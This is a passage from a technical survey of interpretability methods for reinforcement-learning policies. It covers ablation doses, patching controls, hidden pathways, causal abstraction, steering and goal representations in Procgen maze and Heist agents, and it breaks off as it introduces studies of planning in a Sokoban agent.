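Suppose a unit normally lies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and an output equals the unit minus 5. In ordinary play the output stays between −1 and 1. Setting the unit to zero makes the output −5, so the unit looks decisive. Setting it to its average makes the output 0, the middle of the normal range. The unit has the same role in both tests, but zeroing it sends later layers a signal they never receive in play.

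Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a single scale. Take two inputs, x and x′, that differ in the tested content. Let m be the midpoint of the unit's two activations, and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation on x with a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the inputs, and −1 gives the unit its value on the other input. If the unit above is at 6 when an enemy is ahead and at 4 otherwise, setting it to its average of 5 is a dose of 0, but setting it to zero is a dose of −5. Zeroing the unit to remove the information therefore pushes it five times as far past the midpoint as a real frame without an enemy would.

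*Circuit Breaking* (2023) favors the average for a similar reason, since it is the best general guess at a value that later layers no longer receive. But the average isn't always the safer choice. In a policy with ReLUs, a channel that responds only to nearby enemies is zero in most frames, so its average may be a small activation that rarely occurs. Resampling takes the value from a random frame, so it uses only activations that do occur. However, it can insert false information, such as an enemy where there is none, and this may cause some of the damage that would otherwise be attributed to removing the original value. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that least harms the network's performance.

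The choice of replacement value can change a study's main result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a language model that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeroing had also removed components that worked against the prediction, which made the remaining parts look better at producing it than they were. A conclusion is safer if it holds for at least two replacement values. To check this, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with averages instead of zeros.

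### Controls and what they exclude

Suppose a researcher sets channel 12 to a pattern meant to signal "enemy ahead" on frames of empty ground, and the chance of a jump rises from 5% to 70%. Channel 12 may represent enemies, but several other explanations would also predict this increase. Each control below tests one of them.

| Control | Result if the label is right | What that result excludes |
|---|---|---|
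| Add random directions of the same length in the same layer | Little extra jumping | Any change of this size causes jumps |
| Patch from another frame that also has no enemy ahead | Little extra jumping | The act of copying, or the donor's background, causes jumps |
| Write the enemy at a wrong target, such as well behind the agent | Little extra jumping | Any activity in the channel causes jumps |
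| Measure unrelated skills, such as avoiding saws, while the edit is on | Little change | The edit damages the policy in general |

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show how much the equal-size control can matter. They removed blocks from image classifiers by setting each block's output to its average, then repeated the test with the same change shuffled among the channels. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost as much. The 90% interval for the difference, averaged over all the blocks, was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, removing a block was up to 4.2 points worse than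 the shuffled change, so the test can detect when a block's content matters. However, removing MambaVision's blocks does little damage, which leaves less room for a difference to appear.

A random direction can also be too weak a control. Real changes in activations tend to be concentrated in a few channels that later layers use, while a random direction spreads over all channels. Shuffling a real change across channels can put a large change into a channel that is normally barely active, so Kousar and Zia also tried flipping signs at random, which keeps the size of the change in every channel. For a policy, the difference between the activations for two randomly chosen frames, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter control because it follows the layer's normal variation.

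If an edit does nothing, the researcher needs a positive control, an edit of the same kind that is known to work. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the policy doesn't use the representation or the test is broken.

### What acting over time adds

Unlike an image classifier's answer, a policy's action changes what it observes next. If an edit changes one action in ten, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one change in 20 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even a small effect on single steps can therefore alter most episodes. Neighbouring frames are rarely independent, though. If the changes came in blocks of ten steps, 20 steps would contain only two independent blocks, and the probability would fall to 19%.

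A changed action may also make no difference to the outcome. An agent that steps left instead of right can turn around on the next frame, but one that fails to jump at the edge of a pit cannot recover. An intervention can therefore change many actions with little effect on success, or change few actions with a large effect.

**One-step measures** record how the edit changes the action probabilities on a fixed set of saved frames. Since the observations are the same with and without the edit, any difference must come from the edit. These measures also pick up shifts too small to change the chosen action. But the frames come from the unedited agent's play, and the edited agent may soon reach situations they don't include.

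**Whole-episode measures** record rewards, completed levels and causes of death while the agent plays with the edit left on. They include both compounding errors and recoveries, but they are harder to interpret. For example, an ablation that made the agent stand still at the start would eliminate deaths from enemies, which might look as if the agent had become better at avoiding them. Reporting deaths per enemy encountered, alongside the share of levels completed, would prevent this misreading.

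An experiment can also apply the edit for one step and then let the agent continue without it, to see whether the policy recovers. In a network without memory, the edit disappears at the next frame and can affect later play only through the action it changed. In a recurrent policy, the edit can persist in the hidden state, or new observations can erase it. Studies of recurrent policies, including the Sokoban agents discussed later, therefore need to state when they applied the edit and for how long.

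Robot policies often output several movements at once, so the effect of a patch can be measured over a sequence of movements instead of a single action. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) patches the information that passes from a vision-language model to the module that produces actions. It converts the predicted commands into a path through space and measures how far the patch shifts that path, using the same random noise in each run. A shifted path doesn't by itself show whether the robot would complete its task.

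The number of independent observations depends on the claim. For a claim about how one network behaves across CoinRun, the independent observations are levels, not frames. Suppose a study has 500 frames from each of 20 levels, and the effects on two frames from the same level have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the 10,000 frames by 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 196 independent frames. The simplest way to get error bars that account for this correlation is to resample whole levels.

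A claim about what this kind of training produces needs more than one trained network, because each network is a single independent sample no matter how many levels it is tested on. Kousar and Zia, for example, computed their intervals by resampling images. They could not measure variation between training runs because only one trained network of each size is public.

### Activations the network never meets

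An edit can pass every control above and still produce its effect through a mechanism the network never uses in ordinary play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily edits push activations out of their normal range. Suppose two units' activations always lie in a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Patching can combine the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). Each coordinate is normal, but the resulting point (r, r) is about 1.41r from the origin, outside the disc.

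Such departures are often harmless, because they may have no effect on later layers. The danger is that an edit may activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. In their example, four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network predicts class A when the sum of those units is positive. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The steering vector from class B to class A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

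| Activations h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer to A in both cases. In the first case, it works only through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates, so its success doesn't show how the network normally recognizes class A. The steered activations also include −0.5. ReLU outputs are never negative, so in many policies a check for negative values would catch this kind of edit.

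In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test ways of detecting them. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. The distance between the edited activations and the nearest normal ones was a poor indicator of this dependence, with an AUROC of at most 0.62. A better test forced later units back into the ranges they occupy in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

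Edits that a researcher trains to produce a desired answer are especially risky. On a pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of these edits' successes came mostly from those pathways. The problem looked much rarer without planting. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task when Liu and Chen barred the trained edit from the directions that normally carry the answer. The test would have missed some pathways, and nobody has yet measured how common such pathways are in game-playing policies.

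### Backups and counterweights

Backup pathways mainly cause researchers to underestimate the importance of the parts they remove. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to find eight known backups among the 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely picked out the backups (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew once the three heads that normally do the job were removed worked well (0.94). Kousar and Zia found a similar pattern in MambaVision, where removing all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block alone. A policy study that ablates only one channel at a time could miss most of what a group of channels does.

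Ahmad and colleagues argue that some apparent backup components do nothing new after an ablation. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score, and a later component reads that contribution and subtracts 0.4 times its value. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 0.6, because the subtraction disappears too. The later component seems to compensate for the loss even though it applies the same rule before and after the ablation.

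They tested this in four language models by changing the dose gradually. Of 81 later components, 68 had responses with a reliable slope against dose, and 52 of those were counterweights like the one in the example. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). A backup that switched on only after a failure should have shown a threshold instead. These components were selected, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere, but varying the dose would be easy to add to a policy experiment.

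Redundancy also means that when one set of parts works, others may work too. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, small subnetworks that reproduce a behaviour, from five language models performing a copying task. Circuits found with common words had different connections from those found with rare words, but they worked about equally well on each other's words. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different circuits.

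### Causal abstraction and the mapping problem

Patching can also test a whole explanation. Suppose someone proposes that a policy follows a program with two variables, whether an enemy is ahead and whether a pit is ahead, and jumps if either is true. Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for the network to follow this program. Researchers first map each variable to a part of the network's activity. The program is a correct summary if changing a variable in the program always leads to the same result as changing the matching activity in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that ablation, patching and steering can all be described in this framework.

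To test the program, the researcher copies the "enemy" activity from a frame with an enemy into a frame with neither hazard. The program predicts a jump. If the receiving frame has a pit and the copied activity comes from a frame without an enemy, the program still predicts a jump, because of the pit. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the program predicts.

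Variables rarely line up with single units, so a method called distributed alignment search learns the mapping. In its usual form, it rotates the layer's activations so that a few of the new coordinates stand for a variable, swaps those coordinates between two runs and rotates back:

ĥ = R⁻¹((I − D) R h_target + D R h_source)

R is the rotation, and D selects the coordinates to swap. Training adjusts R, not the network, to make the network's answers match the program's. A rotation can only describe variables that lie along straight directions. Some networks encode information in other ways, which is one reason to consider more flexible maps.

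Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on flexibility the test becomes trivial. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be counted, as frames made of pixels can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
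- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The second condition matters most. If every frame leaves a unique pattern in a layer, a flexible enough map can identify the frame, compute what the program would do and produce activations that make the later layers do the same. The map then performs the computation that the researcher credits to the network. A probe powerful enough to compute its answer from scratch has the same problem. Pooling and ReLUs can discard information, so a policy's later layers may not meet the second condition exactly.

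Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem can occur even when some of the conditions aren't met. With non-linear maps, they reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on a small network with random weights and 100% on randomly initialized language models, although none of these networks could do the task. Scores from linear maps followed the networks' real abilities more closely as training went on, but they too were sometimes higher than the networks' own scores.

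One reply is that a perfect map may exist but be useless on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves, having found that their non-linear map did badly when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Their maps did generalize to new examples like those in training, so an ordinary held-out set is not a strict enough test.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm, even under a contrived map. In their view, a researcher can still use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but the map may not help to predict behaviour in new situations, which they consider a central purpose of explanation. They suggest that linear maps may predict better because they stay closer to how the network works, and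 they cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models handled unfamiliar versions of a task.

On this view, causal abstraction can still be useful, but a high score under a flexible map is weak evidence by itself. For a policy, the map should also work on levels with new layouts and scenery, and the same kind of map should fail when trained on an untrained copy of the network.

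## Locating the goal inside maze-solving networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a single policy to find out whether the network represents its goal and whether changing that representation would send the agent to a different place. They used patching, direct edits and steering vectors.

The network is one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues trained on Procgen mazes, where a mouse earns a reward by reaching a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it, sometimes goes to the top-right corner, and in a few mazes does neither. This is a mixed form of goal misgeneralization. Even in training, going to the corner was not enough,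 because the agent still had to find the cheese there.

The other 14 networks differed only in the size of the region where the cheese could appear. Those trained with the cheese in a single square or a 2 by 2 region did not pursue it outside the top-right area. This fits the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun work, since tracking the cheese does little to increase reward when its position hardly varies during training.

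### Predicting the agent's choice

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected about 5,000 such mazes and used logistic regression to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Of the 11 features they tried, three had coefficients that kept the same sign across repeated fits:

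- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

Predictions using these three features were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent gets the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as any of the distances grew. Its choice therefore depends on the layout of the maze.

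The last feature is odd, because an agent that was only minimizing its time to the cheese would use the number of steps and ignore straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is thin. The step and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7%. When the researchers fitted the same three features to 13 of the networks, including this one, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three networks and positive in one. The other two features kept their signs in all 13.

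### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels while moving the cheese and picked out 11 whose positive activations moved with it, most clearly channel 55.

They then patched all 11 channels at once with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the patch should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should often change the action when it isn't. Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

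The gap of 29 points is good evidence that the cheese's position in these channels affects what the agent does. A different location wouldn't change every move, since the new position may call for the same move, or the agent may be heading for the corner anyway. Moving the real cheese in the same mazes would have provided a ceiling for comparison. The 11% means that the channels also carry something else that affects the agent's moves, or that mixing activations from two mazes somewhat disrupts the network.

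A second test, on 30 mazes, compared these channels with 11 chosen at random. It measured the change in action probabilities, averaged over all open squares.

| Patched channels | Donor maze has cheese in the same place | Donor maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of their effect remained when the position stayed the same, which was still more than the effect of patching random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels that influence the action unusually strongly, and that averaging over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. The larger gap at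 decision squares supports the second explanation.

### Moving the target by hand

Patching showed that the agent's action depends on the position in these channels, but a changed action does not necessarily move the agent towards the new position. To steer the agent, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a chosen square, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. In other mazes the edit did not draw it there, much as real cheese sometimes fails to attract it.

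To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and computed

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

where a₁ to aₙ are the n moves on the direct route to the target. This is the geometric mean of the moves' probabilities, so long routes don't get low scores merely for being long. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels.

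These numbers are not the chance of reaching the target. If every move on a 20-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole route about 0.02% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 0.07% of the time, roughly four times as often. The measure also doesn't count cases where the agent takes a wrong turn, comes back and still arrives. The share of episodes that end at the target would be easier to interpret.

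Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese outside the 11 channels, which is likely, since real cheese changes the whole layer. But the edits also only crudely imitated the effect of cheese on the 11 channels, raising one activation in each instead of reproducing a natural pattern. Mini and colleagues chose the sizes of the edits by how well they steered the agent, so the values may not be typical of ordinary mazes. Copying all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would separate the two explanations, because any remaining shortfall would have to come from other channels.

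All the methods, even using real cheese, worked less well for squares far from the route between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner. The edits raised the probability of the direct route to a square at every distance, but they did not remove the agent's competing tendency to head for the corner.

### Two vectors that work in one direction

The same layer also responded to steering vectors. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse at the starting square, and subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from those with it. They then added α times this vector to the layer's activations at every step of play.

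Subtracting the vector (α = −1) is guaranteed to work only at the starting square, where it produces exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtraction greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese, but adding the vector (α = 1) did not change that probability.

After the subtraction, the agent behaved in many mazes as if the cheese were not there, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Vectors from mazes with distant cheese are therefore a useful control, since they are real activation differences from the same layer and had little effect. The team also tried random numbers of similar size, but these made the agent's movements incoherent, so that test is weaker evidence about what the cheese vector contains.

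To compute the "top-right vector", the researchers opened a path to the extreme top-right square of a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but the appendix gives this order, which matches the effect they describe.) Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects in the same maze.

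Each vector may carry information about something in the maze to the later layers. This explanation is simpler than treating the vectors as settings for how much the agent wants cheese or the corner. Such settings should change its behaviour whether the vector is added or subtracted. Suppose that later layers respond to a cheese signal that is 0 without cheese and 1 with it, and treat anything above 1 as 1. Subtracting the vector lowers the signal from 1 to 0 and the agent loses track of the cheese, while adding it raises the signal from 1 to 2, which changes nothing. For the corner, suppose the signal means "there is an open path up here" and is 0 in an ordinary maze. Adding the vector raises it to 1, while subtracting it gives −1, which a ReLU turns back into 0.

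No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that tuning α made no appreciable difference. Measuring the action probabilities at many values of α, as Ahmad and colleagues did with doses in language models, would show whether the response levels off where the explanation predicts.

### A goal or a location

Mini and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the network represents where the cheese is and that this representation influences where the agent goes. This is narrower than their claim to have found internal representations of the network's goals. An agent's destination depends both on where things are and on which of them it pursues, so moving the cheese's apparent position can send the agent somewhere new without changing what it pursues.

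If "the goal of getting cheese" just means whatever part of the network draws the agent towards a place that normally contains cheese, then channel 55 belongs to that part and nothing more is needed. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it leaves out the interesting fact that the agent sometimes detects the cheese and goes to the corner anyway. A representation of the agent's preference would differ between those mazes and the ones where it takes the cheese. Editing that representation should change the agent's choice without changing the represented position of the cheese. The top-right vector might seem to do this, but it came from a change in the walls, so it may only signal an open path.

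The single-activation edit is still one of the clearer directed interventions on a policy, because the researchers chose the destination in advance. The cheese vector also provides some evidence of necessity. There is no mechanistic account of how later layers determine whether the agent heads for the cheese or the corner, and all the internal tests used the same trained network.

### Where the wrong turn happens

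The last convolutional layer may provide part of the missing explanation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project on the same network, first compared two mazes that differ by one wall, which makes the path to the cheese go up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations differed greatly between the two mazes. In mazes with the cheese in its training region, when the channel's total activation was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly went up.

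When the cheese was elsewhere, the same high activation no longer reliably indicated that the cheese lay upward, but the agent still went up in about 95% of cases. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moves to the right. When its total activation was above 30 at a decision square outside the training conditions, the agent went right 98% of the time, although the cheese lay that way in only 33% of the mazes. The final layers seem to use these channels in the same way in both settings, but outside the training conditions the channels no longer reliably indicate where the cheese is.

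The project tested channel 121 by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. It newly reached the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes and newly missed it in 3.5%. This necessity test supports the label "go up" well, because the prediction was made beforehand and zero is a normal value for the channel. It is weaker evidence about goals, because weakening any tendency to go up should help when the cheese is at the bottom. Zeroing other channels with similar totals would have been a useful control.

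Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used feature maps and saliency maps to study a network from the same family. The first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. In the next block, they found channels that were active near the mouse but none that singled out the cheese. They thought goal misgeneralization might explain this. The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found at a similar depth make that explanation unlikely, at least for the network Mini and colleagues studied. They also show that findings can depend heavily on which layer and maze a researcher inspects.

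Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a subgoal on the way to the cheese. If so, an agent already in the corner should turn towards the cheese. Instead, the agent moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This counts against the subgoal idea, but they tested it in only one maze.

### Agents with several targets

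In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. Researchers building on the maze study trained a five-layer convolutional network on this game and found that the objects shared channels, though they had expected separate channels for each. When they replayed the same moves with a different object at the end of a corridor, the channels' average activations followed nearly the same curve, shifted up or down.

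These averages jumped whenever the agent collected an object. Activations around the object were strongly negative beforehand and close to zero afterwards. The researchers concluded that negative values mark places the agent still has to visit.

They tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Normally the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first 52% of the time. The green-key result fits their account, because raising the activations makes them look like those from later in the game. They could not explain why lowering the activations favoured the red key.

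Adding the same number everywhere redirected the agent very reliably, even though this edit supplies no information about the green key or its position. Steering results in general therefore need careful interpretation, because an edit can change an agent's target without containing a representation of the new one.

A more specific edit gave stronger evidence. The researchers set activations in three of the arms to zero, a value that occurs in ordinary play, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time. When they swapped the objects, it still avoided the zeroed regions. These activations thus seem to encode where to go next and little about what is there. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one network, in a maze unlike those it trained on.

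A decision transformer receives part of its goal, the requested total reward, as an input. It learns from recorded games to predict the action that leads to that reward, so the same network can play well or badly depending on the request. In one small study, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads played on a grid with moving obstacles and a goal square. It reached the goal and avoided obstacles when the requested reward was 0.9, but stayed away from the goal when the requested reward was −1, the penalty for a collision.

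Replacing one head's output with its average made the agent enter the goal from above even when the request was −1. Doing the same to the other head made it hit obstacles when the request was 0.9. These were individual examples, not counts over many games, but the weights provide some independent support. The network received an object code and a colour code for each square: 2 and 5 for a wall, 6 and 2 for an obstacle, and 8 and 1 for the goal. For the square directly ahead, the direct path from input to output favoured "forward" over "right" by

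0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code

which is −3.17 for a wall, 0.14 for an obstacle and 1.42 for the goal. This path discourages walking into walls but hardly reacts to obstacles, so avoiding obstacles has to depend on something else. That agrees with what happened when the researchers removed the second head. It is a small piece of a mechanistic account, and it was possible because the network had one layer and the researchers had removed its normalization steps.

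### Internal changes that behaviour does not show

All these studies examined fully trained networks. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, followed networks through training in a simpler world, an open 11 by 11 grid with a mouse and a piece of cheese. In most of their runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and placed at random in the rest. As training progressed, the agents typically went from moving up or left at random, to heading for the top-left corner, to going to the cheese wherever it was.

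A susceptibility measures how a part of the network, C, responds when training puts more weight on one starting state, s. Let G(w) be the regret of a network with weights w, meaning how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. Elliott and colleagues sample many sets of weights close to the trained weights w*, favouring those with low regret, and estimate

χ_C(s) = −Cov(G(w) − G(w*), G_s(w) − G(w))

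where G_s is the regret in episodes that start from s, and the first term counts only changes to C. A positive value means that more training weight on s would make that part of the network more complex, in the sense that fewer nearby settings of its weights would do equally well.

At the start of the final phase, the agents did well from every starting state, but the susceptibilities fell into two clusters. The first contained states where the mouse was below the cheese, to its right, or both, so heading for the top-left corner already worked, and the second contained the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network had kept a simpler procedure for the first cluster and added a more complex one for the second. Over the rest of the phase, the clusters began to merge and the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about seven, while the policy stayed nearly the same.

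Differences like these also appeared when the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere. In 79.2% of 101 such runs, one or two of the four directions from cheese to mouse stood out early in training, and which ones stood out varied from run to run. When the researchers started the mouse directly to the right of the cheese in 30% of training episodes, "right" became the only direction to stand out in 77 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% of runs with uniform training.

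Elliott and colleagues used steering to test whether the clusters reflect something real in the computation. They recorded a layer's activations, mirrored the cheese to the other side of the mouse and recorded again. Then they added a growing fraction of the difference between the two recordings to the original activations until the network no longer preferred to move towards the cheese. In the last hidden layer, directions that stood out needed a larger fraction than the others in 76% of 79 runs, with an average gap of 0.076. The gap was reliable from the third convolutional block onwards, but slightly reversed in the first block.

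The steering test supports the claim that networks with nearly the same behaviour can handle directions differently inside, but it is weaker evidence for separate procedures. A direction could also be hard to steer because the network's preferred action there outscores the alternatives by a wider margin. Comparing the action scores before the edit would test this.

The two measures also disagreed late in training. By then, the susceptibility criterion picked out directions in only 2 of 97 runs, but the directions that had stood out earlier were still harder to steer, by 0.127 on average. This suggests that the network still did not treat all directions alike. In another set of runs, "right" and "down" were harder to steer even when the susceptibilities did not single them out. Elliott and colleagues report these mismatches but have no explanation for them.

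### Whether a goal can be read off a network

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement of a network's internals can establish objectively what its goal is. Their main argument against looking inside can be set out like this:

1. Many different internal arrangements can lead to pursuit of the same goal.
2. A probe for goals has to rely on something that systems with the same goal have in common.
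3. So a probe that works on some systems may fail on others with the same goal, and even on one system that pursues its goal in more than one way.

The maze studies give the first premise plenty of support. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that the choice of colour channel for detecting the goal was arbitrary. The susceptibility study found that agents with the same task and nearly the same policy singled out different directions. Even within the network that Mini and colleagues studied, cheese tracking was spread over at least 11 channels.

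The conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a universal goal detector, but much less of a problem for a study of one network. Mini and colleagues found out what channel 55 does in this network by changing it, and did not assume that it means "cheese" in every maze agent. Another network would need its own experiments.

In another test, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained linear and non-linear probes to predict a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. But raw weights are poorly suited to this kind of probing, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing what it computes. The test has little bearing on the maze results, because it involved no activations or interventions and its networks classified data points rather than choosing actions.

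Two of their other points are harder to answer. One is that a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Channel 121 is a real example, where the same activation indicated the way to the cheese in training mazes and often the way to the corner in others. "Go up" described its effect in both kinds of maze, but "the cheese is up" was true only in the training mazes. An internal feature can therefore affect behaviour consistently even if what it indicates about the goal changes.

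Goals can also always be described more finely. The agent might be after cheese, yellow things, or a certain pattern of pixels, and the edits to channel 55 do not show which. Researchers could narrow the options with more experiments, such as replacing the cheese with a yellow object of another shape and checking whether the 11 channels track it and whether the agent goes to it. Such experiments would never leave exactly one description, but the same is true of most scientific claims about what a system responds to. The practical test of a description is whether it predicts what happens in new mazes and after new edits.

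In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predict agents' choices from their behaviour alone, without examining the networks' hidden layers. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some on one object and others on two in sequence. They then gave each agent a choice between every pair of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. Using one score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Researchers could compute the same scores before and after editing a hidden layer to help determine whether the edit changed the agent's preferences or only where it locates one object.

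## Testing for plans inside a Sokoban agent

The maze agents only had to reach one place. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid, and the order and direction of the pushes matter. The agent can't pull boxes or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent runs out of time. Researchers therefore often use Sokoban to test planning, and several have looked for plans inside the networks that play it.

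### The network and the first hints

Guez and colleagues introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that stores its memory as a grid of channels instead of a list of numbers and updates it with convolutions. The usual version, DRC(3,3), stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times, called internal ticks, before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one position for each square of the board, so a researcher can look up what the network stores about a particular square. The filters cover 3 by 3 positions, so one pass through a layer carries information at most one square, except for a pooling step that broadcasts a summary of the whole board.

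The training is model-free, so the designers give the agent neither a model of the game's rules nor a search procedure. By contrast, the MuZero agent learns an explicit model of its environment and searches through it before each move. The DRC still rivalled such agents at Sokoban, learned from relatively little data and coped with different numbers of boxes. It also solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps first. In the copy trained for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that applies learned rules of thumb over several passes.

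### Defining a plan and probing for it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a DRC(3,3) agent plans by examining its internals. The agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence behavior. Definitions in reinforcement learning usually also require an explicit model of the environment. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because a model-free agent lacks such a model by design.

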